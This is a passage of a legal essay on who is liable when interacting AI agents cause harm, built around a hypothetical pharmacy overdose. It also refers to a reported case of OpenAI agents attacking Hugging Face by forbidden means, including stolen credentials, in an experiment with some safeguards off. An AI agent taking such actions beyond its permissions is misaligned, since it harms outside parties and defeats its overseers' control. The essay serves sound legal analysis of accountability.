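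Herbosch proposes shifting the burden of proof instead. The European Union considered but did not adopt a rule under which a court would presume the causal link once the victim had proved fault and harm. He argues that such a shift would at least encourage companies to keep careful logs.

### Scope of liability

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that some failures in multi-agent systems lie outside negligence law. It concludes that cascades in which a local problem spreads through a network of well-behaved agents "have no proximate cause in the sense ...". If that were true of every cascade, the manufacturer's misread "10.5K" could never lead to liability, however careless the manufacturer had been.

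When agents belong to different principals, each of which controls and sees only part of the system, it may be impossible to trace a causal chain back to any one party. The problem is much smaller when a single company deploys all the agents, because it chose how they connect and can usually see the messages between them.

Proximate cause also does not require a single starting point. Under the Restatement, a defendant is liable for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. Connecting the agents without testing them would be careless of the pharmacy group because patients might get the wrong dose, and that is what happened. This holds however many agents handled the order in between. The group also cannot easily argue that a later agent broke the chain of causation, because that agent was its own too.

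Part of the argument by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues does apply to a single deployer. They point out that some harms are visible only across a whole population, so no individual incident supports a claim. If a retail group's pricing agents drift into following each other's price increases, each customer may pay a few cents more, but none can show that a particular purchase would have been cheaper.

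The outcome can also depend on how broadly the court describes the foreseeable harm. The pharmacy group would say that nobody could have foreseen this dosing agent ignoring this field when this tablet ran out. The patient would say that anyone could foresee a wrong dose if agents failed to pass on a change of product. Herbosch supports the patient's approach, since negligence law requires only that the general category of harm be foreseeable.

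Lior also favours describing the failure in highly general terms. She argues that AI companies sell their systems knowing that the systems may pursue goals other than the ones people gave them. If a victim had to show that the exact failure was foreseeable, companies could always escape liability. She notes that the Restatement leaves the choice of description to the "judgment and common sense" of those who decide the facts.

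Foreseeing only that "AI may cause harm" should not be enough, because every accident would then meet the foreseeability requirement. A sensible middle course is to describe the type of interaction failure and the type of injury, such as lost information about a medicine leading to a wrong dose. Researchers have now published several lists of such failures, which makes it harder for a deployer to call a familiar type unforeseeable.

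Herbosch relies partly on the agents he considers having specific tasks, which makes the likely injuries easy to name. He accepts that with more general systems, even the category of harm could be unpredictable. That would not weaken the patient's claim, because the pharmacy's agents had narrow jobs. It could matter more for general-purpose agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, although OpenAI had two months of earlier warnings in that case.

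### Inferring carelessness from the accident

Sometimes the patient will have no evidence of what the pharmacy group did wrong. Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury may infer carelessness from the accident itself. In the classic case, from England in 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He did not have to explain how it fell, because barrels do not normally fall like that unless somebody has been careless.

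Ramakrishnan describes two versions of res ipsa loquitur in American law. In the older one, the victim shows that something under the defendant's exclusive control caused the injury. In the Restatement's more flexible version, the victim shows that this type of accident ordinarily happens because a class of actors that includes the defendant has been negligent. He finds that the idea of control helps little against AI developers. It is more useful against a deployer that runs every agent, although a deployer that rents its models from vendors may deny that its control was exclusive.

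The patient would have a fair argument under either version, because pharmacies that take care do not ordinarily send out double doses, whether people or machines fill the orders. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Lior similarly argues that when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data.

The inference of negligence is weaker for unfamiliar tasks. Herbosch stresses that even a well-designed and well-trained agent sometimes makes harmful errors, so an error alone does not prove that anyone was careless. Jurors don't know from common experience how often a carefully built team of logistics agents will order ten times too much material. Even when the doctrine applies, it normally permits the jury to find negligence but does not require it to.

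The closest case to the problem of not knowing which agent failed is *Ybarra v. Spangard*, which California's Supreme Court decided in 1944. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke up with a lasting shoulder injury. Because he had been unconscious, he could not say which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. The court held that everyone who had controlled his body, or the equipment that might have injured him, could be called on to explain their conduct. He did not first have to identify the person or instrument responsible.

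The pharmacy's patient also could not see what went wrong, and the group is far better placed to explain it. But many courts confine *Ybarra* to cases much like its own, where an unconscious patient depended on a small team who all owed a duty of care. A patient at home was not in the software vendors' care in that way. *Ybarra* is also less necessary against a single deployer, because the patient already knows which company must explain the harm. It would be most useful for bringing the vendors into the case as well, but courts are most likely to resist that use.

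Ramakrishnan proposes a new version of this inference for AI. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, the victim should be able to reach the jury without further proof of carelessness. A stronger version would make the defendant prove that it took reasonable care. His proposal concerns individual models, but none of the three agents in the pharmacy case malfunctioned, so a court would have to apply it to the combined system, which clearly did something no pharmacy system should do.

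### What AB 316 leaves open

California's AB 316 created section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, on which LASST relies against OpenAI. The section bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, so the pharmacy group could not answer the patient's claim in a California court by saying that it bears no responsibility because the agents produced the overdose among themselves.

Lior recalls that Air Canada tried an argument of this sort, describing its chatbot as a separate legal entity after the chatbot promised a customer a discount. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. AI developers have been more cautious in American courts, according to Ramakrishnan. He found no case in which a developer had defended itself by calling a model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. In the cases he examined, developers argued that they had taken reasonable precautions.

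AB 316 still allows that answer, along with other affirmative defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies. The patient must still prove every element of negligence, and the pharmacy group could argue that a trial order would not have revealed the problem, that this kind of mix-up was unforeseeable, or that the dosing agent's vendor is partly to blame for poor documentation.

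AB 316 bars a deployer from arguing that its agents caused the harm by themselves, but the deployer can still argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agents would do. These arguments may be hard to tell apart, because a deployer can use much the same evidence for both. AB 316 will therefore matter most where a company's only defence is that its software acted independently.

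### Is negligence good enough?

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims against the developers of general-purpose models, though many legal scholars prefer strict liability or product liability for AI. Part of the reason is that negligence is flexible. It covers harm from systems that a company uses internally and never sells, which product liability may miss. It also takes account of an activity's benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. Under strict liability, a developer that had to pay for every injury might withhold a useful capability.

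He adds an argument about harms too large for a company to pay for. Suppose a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% risk of disaster. The disaster would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, a disaster would bankrupt the developer either way, so it has no legal incentive to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might save the company by persuading a jury that it took reasonable care. The same logic applies on a smaller scale to a deployer whose agents could cause more harm than it could pay for.

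This argument works only if companies know roughly what a court will consider careful. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the norms for all of these are still emerging. The uncertainty is probably greater for interactions between agents, because much existing practice is about testing single models.

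Litigation may not fill the gap quickly. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the threat of lawsuits can discourage companies from looking for risks. If a pharmacy group tests its agents together and finds a problem, the results are evidence that it knew of the danger, and it could face punitive damages if it does not act. Independent experts may also be hard to find, since many have professional or financial ties to the AI industry. He therefore considers liability alone inadequate and calls for regulation that requires companies to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

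Unsettled standards do not always favour the defendant. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A deployer that did not test its agents together may therefore be negligent even if other companies do not run such tests either. The patient would still need an expert to persuade a jury that such a test was practical when the pharmacy group connected its three agents.

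## Is a deployer liable for its agents without fault of its own?

Product liability aside, a deployer is probably not liable for an interaction failure under current US or English law unless it was itself at fault. A rule without that condition would help the patient in the pharmacy case, who would not need an expert to explain which test the group should have run. Two existing doctrines are close to such a rule. An employer is liable for its employees' wrongs however careful it was, and anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the harm it causes. Several scholars want courts or legislatures to extend one of these doctrines to AI.

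### How vicarious liability works

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, as quoted in an H2O casebook, makes an employer liable for "an employee who commits a tort while acting within the scope of employment". A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or fraud. The victim therefore has to prove that whoever caused the harm was an employee, that the employee committed a tort, and that the tort was connected to the job.

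Suppose a human pharmacist employed by the group misreads a prescription and gives a patient the wrong dose. The pharmacist was careless while doing the work the group pays for, so the group is liable, even if it hired and trained its staff well.

Disputes are often about whether the employee's act was connected to the job. According to Geistfeld (2024), courts consider the type of work and the employee's motive. Gabriel Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival (reported in Laurie Voss, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, 2026).

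Voss observes that OpenAI's agents pursued the goal the company had set them by means it had forbidden. That makes them more like the rough bouncer than the jealous one, so OpenAI could not easily argue that the attack was unrelated to their work. Its much simpler defence is that the agents are not employees.

### Why agents do not fit

Diamantis (2023) explains in *Vicarious Liability for AI* that when A harms B, the legal analysis usually begins with what A is. A may have to pay if A is a person, but B bears the loss if A is a typhoon. Software is neither a person nor a natural event, so it cannot commit a tort for which an employer could be liable. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) concludes that employers' liability "cannot apply" to algorithms, even when a company that uses them appears to behave like one that uses people. California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its software's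 autonomy, but it does not give the software the legal status of an employee.

A legislature could remove this obstacle by declaring that agents count as employees, but the patient would still face another, as replacing the three agents with people shows. A stock clerk swaps the tablets and records the change where the rules require. A label clerk, whose screen shows only the original order, writes "take two tablets". A packer checks that the parcel contains the product and the label that the other two supplied. The patient gets a double dose, but probably none of the three was careless. Without a tort by an employee, the group could not be vicariously liable.

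The answer changes if the label clerk could see the substitution and ignored it, because a court would then call the clerk careless. With software, it is not obvious which clerk is the right comparison. The dosing agent's vendor did not build it to read the substitution field, so the agent could be like a clerk whose screen doesn't show the substitution or like one who never looks at that part of the screen. Ramakrishnan lists this kind of "baseline problem" among the difficulties of vicarious liability for AI.

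Meeting a specification does not settle liability either. The specification describes what the pharmacy group bought, and the patient never agreed to it. If a court compared the dosing agent with a careful pharmacist, who would check the tablet's strength before writing the label, the agent would fall short even though it worked as its vendor promised.

### Acts that are wrongful only in combination

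In *Credit Lyonnais Bank Nederland v Export Credits Guarantee Department* (1999), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered whether an employer is liable when an employee's acts become wrongful only in combination with other acts. *The Case of the Singaporean Rogue and the Corrupt Civil Servant* (Fordham, 1999) describes how a trader, Chong, invented export deals and sold a bank forged documents that appeared to promise payment by foreign buyers. A British government department guaranteed such payments. One of its underwriters, Pillai, took bribes from Chong and issued guarantees for the fictitious deals. Chong obtained more than £10 million from the bank before he disappeared in 1988.

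The bank sued the department. Issuing guarantees was part of Pillai's job, and the Court of Appeal had found that doing so was not in itself a tort. The fraud also required the acts that deceived the bank, which both sides accepted were outside Pillai's employment. Lord Woolf, with whom the other four judges agreed, held that an employer is vicariously liable only if every act needed to complete the tort falls within the course of employment, whoever performs it. The department did not have to pay, although Pillai could have been personally liable for the whole fraud.

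This ruling protects a single deployer less than it may seem to. The bank lost because some of the necessary acts lay outside the employment, but everything the pharmacy's agents did was part of the group's business. Lord Woolf also said that when people commit a tort jointly, a court can ask whether their acts, taken together, amount to a tort within the scope of the employee's job. He was willing to count even an outsider's acts if the outsider was in a joint enterprise with the employee and the employer would have been liable had the employee done everything alone.

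The patient's difficulty is that a tortfeasor is someone who has committed a tort. Pillai and Chong had planned a fraud together. The English case of *The Koursk* (1924) requires "concerted action to a common end" before people count as joint wrongdoers. The pharmacy's agents had a common end, but it was to fill a prescription, and each did its part without any fault that a court would recognise in a person. Lord Woolf's reasoning therefore supports combining the acts of people who are already wrongdoers, but not treating a combination of innocent acts as a wrong.

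OpenAI's agents would fit his reasoning better if courts could treat them as people. They divided up the work of attacking Hugging Face, and some of their acts, such as using stolen credentials, would be wrongful even for a person acting alone.

Fordham finds Lord Woolf's logic convincing but the result harsh. The bank could not have suffered the loss without Pillai's dishonesty, and because Chong had vanished and Pillai was dead, only the department could compensate it. She would have preferred a more flexible limit on what counts as the course of employment.

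### An American counterpart

The closest American case concerns constitutional rights. In December 1977, police in Utah arrested Ronald Garcia for driving under the influence of alcohol. He took a barbiturate overdose while alone in a hospital examining room. A doctor who did not know about the overdose approved his transfer to the county jail after officers said staff there could observe him. The jail's medic ordered checks every 15 to 20 minutes, but an officer with only first-aid training checked about every 30. Garcia was still unconscious at 8:30 pm, almost five hours after he arrived. Less than two hours later, staff found him apparently dead, and he died in hospital in January. The jail had a written policy of sending unconscious prisoners to hospital, but in practice it admitted unconscious prisoners who seemed drunk.

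In *Garcia v. Salt Lake County* (1985), a jury found that the county had violated Garcia's rights but that none of the five individual defendants had. The county argued that this made no sense, but Chief Judge Holloway upheld the verdict because "the combined acts or omissions of several employees" who follow a policy can violate a person's rights even if no single employee does.

The same federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, returned to this idea in *Crowson v. Washington County* (2020). It held that a jail nurse had not violated a prisoner's rights, but it recognised that a policy may be unlawful because it divides responsibility so that no single officer can prevent the harm. This closely resembles what happened in the pharmacy, where the stock agent had the information about the substitution but the dosing agent wrote the label.

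However, both cases arose under a federal civil rights statute that makes a county liable for its own policies and excludes vicarious liability. The plaintiffs also had to prove deliberate indifference, which is worse than carelessness. The patient could use the cases' reasoning to argue that the pharmacy group organised its agents badly, but that would again be a claim about the group's own fault.

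### Should agents count as employees?

Lior supports extending employers' liability to AI partly because an AI agent has no money, while the company behind it can pay victims, buy insurance and improve its monitoring. She also thinks there is no need to ask whether an agent was doing its job, since it exists only to carry out tasks for people. In her view, the principal would be liable even if its agent pursued the wrong goal.

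She would hold liable whoever can most influence the agent through supervision and guidance. This will often be the developer while the technology is new, and more often the operator once it is widely used. Companies that share control would each be liable for the full loss. In the pharmacy case, the group is the obvious candidate because it connected the agents, but a vendor that kept control over its agent could also be liable.

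Diamantis (2022) proposes a more precise test in *Employed Algorithms*, under which a company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and gains substantial benefits from it. The company is then liable for the algorithm as it would be for a human employee. The pharmacy group would probably meet both conditions for all three agents. Diamantis is more cautious in a later essay, where he finds that most available models of vicarious liability fail his criteria for a good one.

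Gabison and Xian consider the comparison with human agents imperfect, because an agency relationship requires both sides to consent and a language model cannot genuinely do so. They still think negligence combined with vicarious liability may suit agents as they become more autonomous. They also warn about teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to the others. If liability depended only on the orchestrator's conduct, nobody would have a legal incentive to improve the agents below it.

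According to Voss, Weil objects that employers' liability is unavailable because models are neither people nor employees. This is correct under current law, but it is a weaker argument against reform, because Diamantis knows that algorithms are not legally employees and wants to change that. A more serious problem is that even if a company is liable "just as if" its software were human, the victim must still identify something that would have been a tort if a human had done it. The proposals therefore work well when one agent makes an obvious mistake but do much less for the victim of an interaction failure.

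### Treating agents' acts as the company's own

Another approach would attribute the agent's act directly to the company, without going through an employee. A post on the forum LessWrong, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. If Google ran Kimi, a Chinese model, on its own hardware, Google would be responsible for what Kimi did. Where a wrong requires intent, the court would consider whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. The proposal also covers crimes.

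In the discussion below the post, one critic accepts that dog owners should pay the medical bills when their dog bites someone, but finds it absurd to treat them as if they had bitten the victim themselves. Another critic says the law does not impose strict liability for machines that malfunction. A supporter argues that negligence gives companies a reason not to look for risks, and that a no-fault rule would remove it because they would have to pay either way.

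Diamantis similarly argues in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that an algorithm's conduct could count as the corporation's own. The law already treats employees' conduct this way because corporations control and benefit from what employees do, and he argues that the same reasons apply to their algorithms.

The LessWrong post does not discuss harm that several agents cause together, and the result would depend on how a court applied the rule. If the court attributed all three acts to the pharmacy group and considered them together, the group would have doubled the strength of the tablet and then told the patient to take two. Any pharmacist who did both would be careless, so the group could be negligent even though each act was blameless on its own.

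But the post also says that a court should evaluate Google's Gemini as if it were a private individual. If a court evaluated each of the pharmacy's agents separately by that standard, it might find no fault in any of them. To cover interaction failures, a legislature would have to tell courts to judge the agents' acts together. It would also have to decide whether to attribute one agent's knowledge to the others, which resembles the dispute over whether a company knows the sum of what its employees know.

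Counting everything together would treat a company with 200 agents like one person who had read every message any of them received. This would be a strict rule, because almost any failure to pass on information would look careless. Some people would welcome it, since the company chose to divide the work among so many agents. But it would come close to making deployers pay for every interaction failure that injures someone.

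### Abnormally dangerous activities

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not require a wrongful act by anyone. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Debris may hit a neighbour's house even if the crew does everything right, so the company pays for the damage whether or not it was careful.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify as abnormally dangerous. Courts consider whether the activity creates a high risk of harm, whether the harm is likely to be great, and whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. They also consider how uncommon the activity is, whether it is unsuitable for its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. The Restatement (Third) reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when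 everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

Weil wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he explains that training and deploying such systems creates risks for third parties who have no transaction with the developer, and that those harms do not affect the developer's decisions unless it has to pay for them. He accepts that treating software development this way would significantly extend the law.

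Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, relies on AI companies' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that no safeguard is perfect, so some danger remains however careful the company is. He adds that strict liability would spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means in a field that changes so quickly.

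The idea has some historical support. Lior writes that courts tend to apply strict liability to a new technology while its risks are unfamiliar, then move towards negligence as they learn more. She thinks courts should treat AI the same way.

Ryan Calo predicts that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful. This fits the Restatement (Second), which counts an activity's value to the community as one of the factors in deciding whether strict liability applies. The Restatement (Third) has no separate factor for social value, so usefulness should matter less in a court that follows it. But AI companies could argue that AI is in common usage. Driving kills many people, but courts normally apply negligence to it because it is so common. Calo is probably right about ordinary business agents. An experiment with tens of thousands of agents and some of their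 safeguards switched off is much less common, and a court might impose strict liability for it.

Even so, Hugging Face would struggle to use the doctrine against OpenAI. As Porcaro acknowledges, courts have traditionally applied it to activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, and Hugging Face's losses involved data and credentials. OpenAI's safeguards also weaken the argument that care could not have eliminated the risk. Voss notes that a paper on the ExploitGym test, published in May 2026 with OpenAI among its contributors, included an experiment with the company's normal filters on. The filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first tool call in 88.2% of runs and blocked every attempt at an exploit. OpenAI could say that it needed to test its models without filters, but this evidence still supports a negligence claim better than a claim that the danger was unavoidable.

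Gabison and Xian suggest that courts might one day treat multi-agent systems in general as a "risky activity" if cascading failures or collusion between agents harm outsiders too often. The common usage requirement makes this less likely, because courts would probably see frequent harm only once such systems were already in common use.

### Which route would help the pharmacy's patient?

A court would almost certainly reject a claim that running the agents was an abnormally dangerous activity, because a trial order or a simple cross-check would have removed most of the risk, and filling prescriptions is an everyday activity. If the court did accept the claim, it would not matter that every agent met its specification. The patient also suffered a physical injury, which Hugging Face did not.

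Treating the agents as employees could help the patient if the court compared the dosing agent with a careful pharmacist, but the patient would lose if the court instead compared it with a clerk whose screen was incomplete. The result would be much easier to predict if the dosing agent had malfunctioned and written "take ten tablets", because any human who did that would be careless.

The patient would reliably be compensated without proof that the group itself was careless only if courts attributed all the agents' acts to the group and assessed them together. Neither US nor English law has a general rule requiring this for AI agents. For now, the patient has to show that the group combined the agents carelessly or that someone supplied a defective product.

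## Is a group of agents a product, and what would make it defective?

In the European Union, a group of agents can be a product, and a company that built it for its own business can be its manufacturer. American law is less settled. Courts have begun to treat AI software as a product, but a deployer that uses agents without selling them probably doesn't count as a seller. The pharmacy's patient would then have to sue vendors whose agents worked as promised.

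### Are AI agents products in American law?

American courts have traditionally been reluctant to apply strict product liability to software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The leading case on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who used the chatbot app Character.AI, killed himself. The company argued that its app was a service, but in May 2025 the judge let the claims proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) explains that she treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defect was in its design.

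Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling resolved. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) read it as a finding that the app was a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open and notes that the parties settled before the court reached the merits. The judge accepted the product theory only in deciding whether the complaint could go forward, and no other court has to follow her ruling.

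OpenAI is contesting the same point in California, where the courts have consolidated suits over psychological harm and suicides linked to ChatGPT. In its filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the court agreed, the product claims would fail, according to an article in the National Law Review. Each case concerns one chatbot and one user, so these suits won't decide whether three connected agents form a single product.

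The pharmacy's vendors can also object that the patient was hurt by words on a label. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book. But the court distinguished books from technical tools such as aeronautical charts, and a dosing agent is much more like a chart than an encyclopedia. The court suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also qualify as a product.

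AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* raises a broader defence, that the First Amendment may protect what chatbots write. Even if it covers conversation, the defence would be weak in a case about a wrong dose, because pharmacies have long been liable for careless labels.

### Three kinds of defect

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. A bottle with a hidden crack is the usual example. None of the pharmacy's agents departed from its design.

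This category applies less clearly to an agent that makes an occasional mistake, like the forecasting agent that misread "10.5K" as "105K". A victim could say that the misreading departed from the intended design, because the designers meant the agent to read charts correctly. The vendor would answer that every copy of the model is identical and that the design comes with a certain error rate. Courts will probably prefer the vendor's argument, because there is no flawed copy to compare with a sound one.

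A product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. The patient could argue that the dosing agent should have compared the tablet's strength with the original order and stopped when they differed. The vendor would reply that its design was safe in any pharmacy where substitutions appear in the order. If the three agents are treated as one product, an alternative design is easy to identify, because a cross-check before dispatch would have caught the mismatch.

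California makes this easier for victims. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a victim there can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the victim can show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The patient would not have to find an expert to design a better dosing agent.

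The third kind of defect is a missing warning or instruction. The dosing agent's vendor could have stated in one line of its documentation that the agent reads only the original order and ignores substitutions. This may be the patient's best product claim in an American court, because the warning would have cost nothing and concerned the vendor's own product. The patient would still have to show that the vendor could have foreseen the risk, and that someone at the pharmacy group would have read the warning and acted on it.

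### The component parts doctrine

A vendor's strongest defence is that it supplied only a component. Under the Restatement, the seller of a component is liable if the component itself is defective. The seller of a sound component, such as a valve, does not have to check the design of every boiler its customers build. It is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm.

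The stock agent's vendor would probably avoid liability under this rule, because its agent picked a suitable medicine and recorded the change where its specification required. The vendor of a general-purpose language model inside one of the agents would have a stronger defence, because it supplies the same model for thousands of uses and knows little about any of them. But a vendor whose engineers helped the pharmacy group decide which fields to pass between agents would have taken part in the integration, and could be liable even if its own agent had no defect.

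In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), a sailor's family sued the makers of pumps and valves that the Navy had used with other companies' asbestos parts. California's Supreme Court ruled for the makers, but it left room for liability where the defendant's own product contributed substantially to the harm, or where the defendant participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use. The patient can argue that the dosing agent wrote the fatal line on the label and so contributed more to the harm than a bare pump did.

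The US Supreme Court was more generous to victims in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), another asbestos case. It required a manufacturer to warn of dangers from a part that its product needs, if the manufacturer has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous and no reason to believe users will realise this. By analogy, a vendor whose agent works only when another agent sends it orders would have to warn about dangerous orders. The Court was applying maritime law, so courts do not have to follow the decision in cases outside maritime law.

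### Who assembles agents that choose each other?

The component rule makes sense because somebody designs the finished product and knows what it contains. Suppose the pharmacy group instead uses a coordinating agent that picks a dosing agent for each order from 30 in an online marketplace, and it picks one that ignores substitutions. Nobody at the group chose that combination, and perhaps nobody knew it was possible.

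Since software cannot be liable, the company is the most natural party to treat as the assembler. It decided to let software choose the agents, and it could have limited the choice to agents it had tested. That decision is why it did not know about the particular combination.

The claim against the coordinating agent's vendor is simpler because it doesn't require deciding who assembled the group. The vendor sold a product that selects other agents. If that product never checks whether a candidate reads the necessary fields, the patient can argue that the coordinating agent itself has a design defect.

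The marketplace might also be liable, but state courts have split over similar claims against Amazon. A California appeal court held in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020) that Amazon could be strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery from an outside seller. The Texas Supreme Court held the next year that Amazon could not be strictly liable for a remote control, because Amazon had never owned it.

### Is a deployer that sells nothing a seller?

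American product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, including by leasing them or giving them away commercially. The pharmacy group distributes tablets, but it only uses the agents in its own back office. Someone harmed by the agents therefore cannot sue the group as their seller, just as a customer with food poisoning cannot sue a bakery as a seller of ovens.

The patient would also struggle to win a claim that the tablets were defective. They contained exactly what their manufacturer intended, and in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons* (1985) California's Supreme Court refused to hold a pharmacy strictly liable for a defective prescription drug, partly because it saw dispensing as a professional service. The patient could argue that the tablets and the wrong label together were one defective product, but would have to overcome *Murphy*.

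In the American version of the case, the combination is defective but nobody sold it, and the parts that were sold may not be defective. The result would be different if the group licensed its system to other pharmacies, because it would be distributing the combination. It might also be different if patients used the agents directly through the group's app, which would resemble *Garcia*. A patient's rights could therefore depend on a business arrangement that had no effect on the danger.

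### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle whether a group of agents is a product. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, it classifies AI systems as products and lets victims bring product liability claims under federal law. Victims could sue developers for careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise or a product that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, adds that in some incidents a court could infer a defect from the circumstances.

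The bill is much less helpful against deployers. According to another article in the National Law Review, a deployer may be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without authorisation, and can ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent. If the vendors allowed their agents to be connected, the pharmacy group neither misused them nor modified them without authorisation. The patient would have a clear federal claim against three vendors, each of which would say its own agent was sound. The victim of an interaction failure needs a claim against whoever combined the agents, but the bill's sponsors seem to have had a single developer's product in mind.

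State claims would mostly survive, because the bill would displace state law only where the two conflict (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). Senators Peter Welch and Angus King have joined as sponsors, but Congress has not passed the bill. The only enacted law in the 16 June edition of Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

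Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a Senate bill from June 2025, would instead shield AI developers from civil suits when professionals such as doctors use their tools to serve clients, provided the developers publish certain information about their models. If it covered pharmacists, the patient could lose even the claims against the vendors.

### The EU's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.)

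Software is a product under Article 4. According to the preamble, this includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. The only exception is free and open-source code developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such code into a commercial product can be liable for defects in the code.

The most important part for deployers is the definition of a manufacturer, which covers anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use". A company puts a product into service when it first uses it in the EU in the course of business, if nobody has already placed it on the market. A company that builds an agent system and runs it in-house can therefore be liable even if it never sells the system.

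Some companies may not expect to count as manufacturers of software they wrote for their own use. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) tells small Austrian businesses that using software internally does not make them manufacturers. That is right for an accountant who drafts letters with ChatGPT, but it is less safe to assume for software a company has written for itself, including Januschewsky's own desktop tools, if somebody outside the company gets hurt.

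Two judgments under the 1985 rules show where the line may fall. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital ruined a donor kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid that another public hospital had prepared. The EU's Court of Justice held that the fluid fell under the product rules even though nobody had sold it and the hospitals belonged to the same authority. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a French hospital burned a patient with a heated mattress it had bought. The Court held that the product rules did not govern the hospital's liability, because it had only used a product made by someone else to provide a service.

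The pharmacy group bought agents and combined them itself, so it resembles both hospitals. If it wrote the program that passes orders between the agents, that program is software and therefore a product. The three agents would be its components, since the Directive defines a component as any item "integrated into, or inter-connected with, a product". The group would be the manufacturer of the whole. If it had only switched on a connection that a vendor offered, it would have a fairly strong argument that it was a user, like the French hospital.

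Even then, the group might count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified one of the agents. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes a product's performance, purpose or type in a way that was not foreseen in its maker's risk assessment, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. Connecting a dosing agent to an agent that swaps tablet strengths could meet both conditions.

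### Defects that come from other products

European courts ask whether a product provides the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. This standard helps the patient because it does not depend on what the vendor promised the pharmacy group, so an agent can be defective even if it meets its specification.

Article 7 also requires the court to consider "the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products" that people can be expected to use with it. So an interaction failure can count as a defect in a single agent. Any vendor that sells dosing agents to pharmacies should expect stock systems to substitute a different strength, so an agent that cannot handle a substitution is arguably unsafe. A warning would not necessarily protect the vendor from liability, because according to the preamble, a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe.

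The court must also consider a product's ability to learn. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. A deployer could hardly defend itself by arguing that it did not expect its agents to coordinate as they did.

The Directive resembles the American component rule in one respect. A component's manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect in the finished product came from that product's design or from instructions given by the product's manufacturer. The stock agent's vendor could use this defence. The dosing agent's vendor would have more trouble using it, because the patient can argue that the dosing agent itself is defective.

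For agents that choose one another, the European test is control. A manufacturer is responsible for components that it connects or authorises others to connect. The preamble gives the example of a smart television whose maker advertises a video application that customers have to download elsewhere, and says the maker is liable for defects in the application. It excludes a company that merely makes a connection technically possible or recommends certain brands. A vendor that presents a marketplace of 30 dosing agents as part of its coordinating agent looks much like the television maker, while a vendor that only publishes an open interface does not.

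### What the patient must prove

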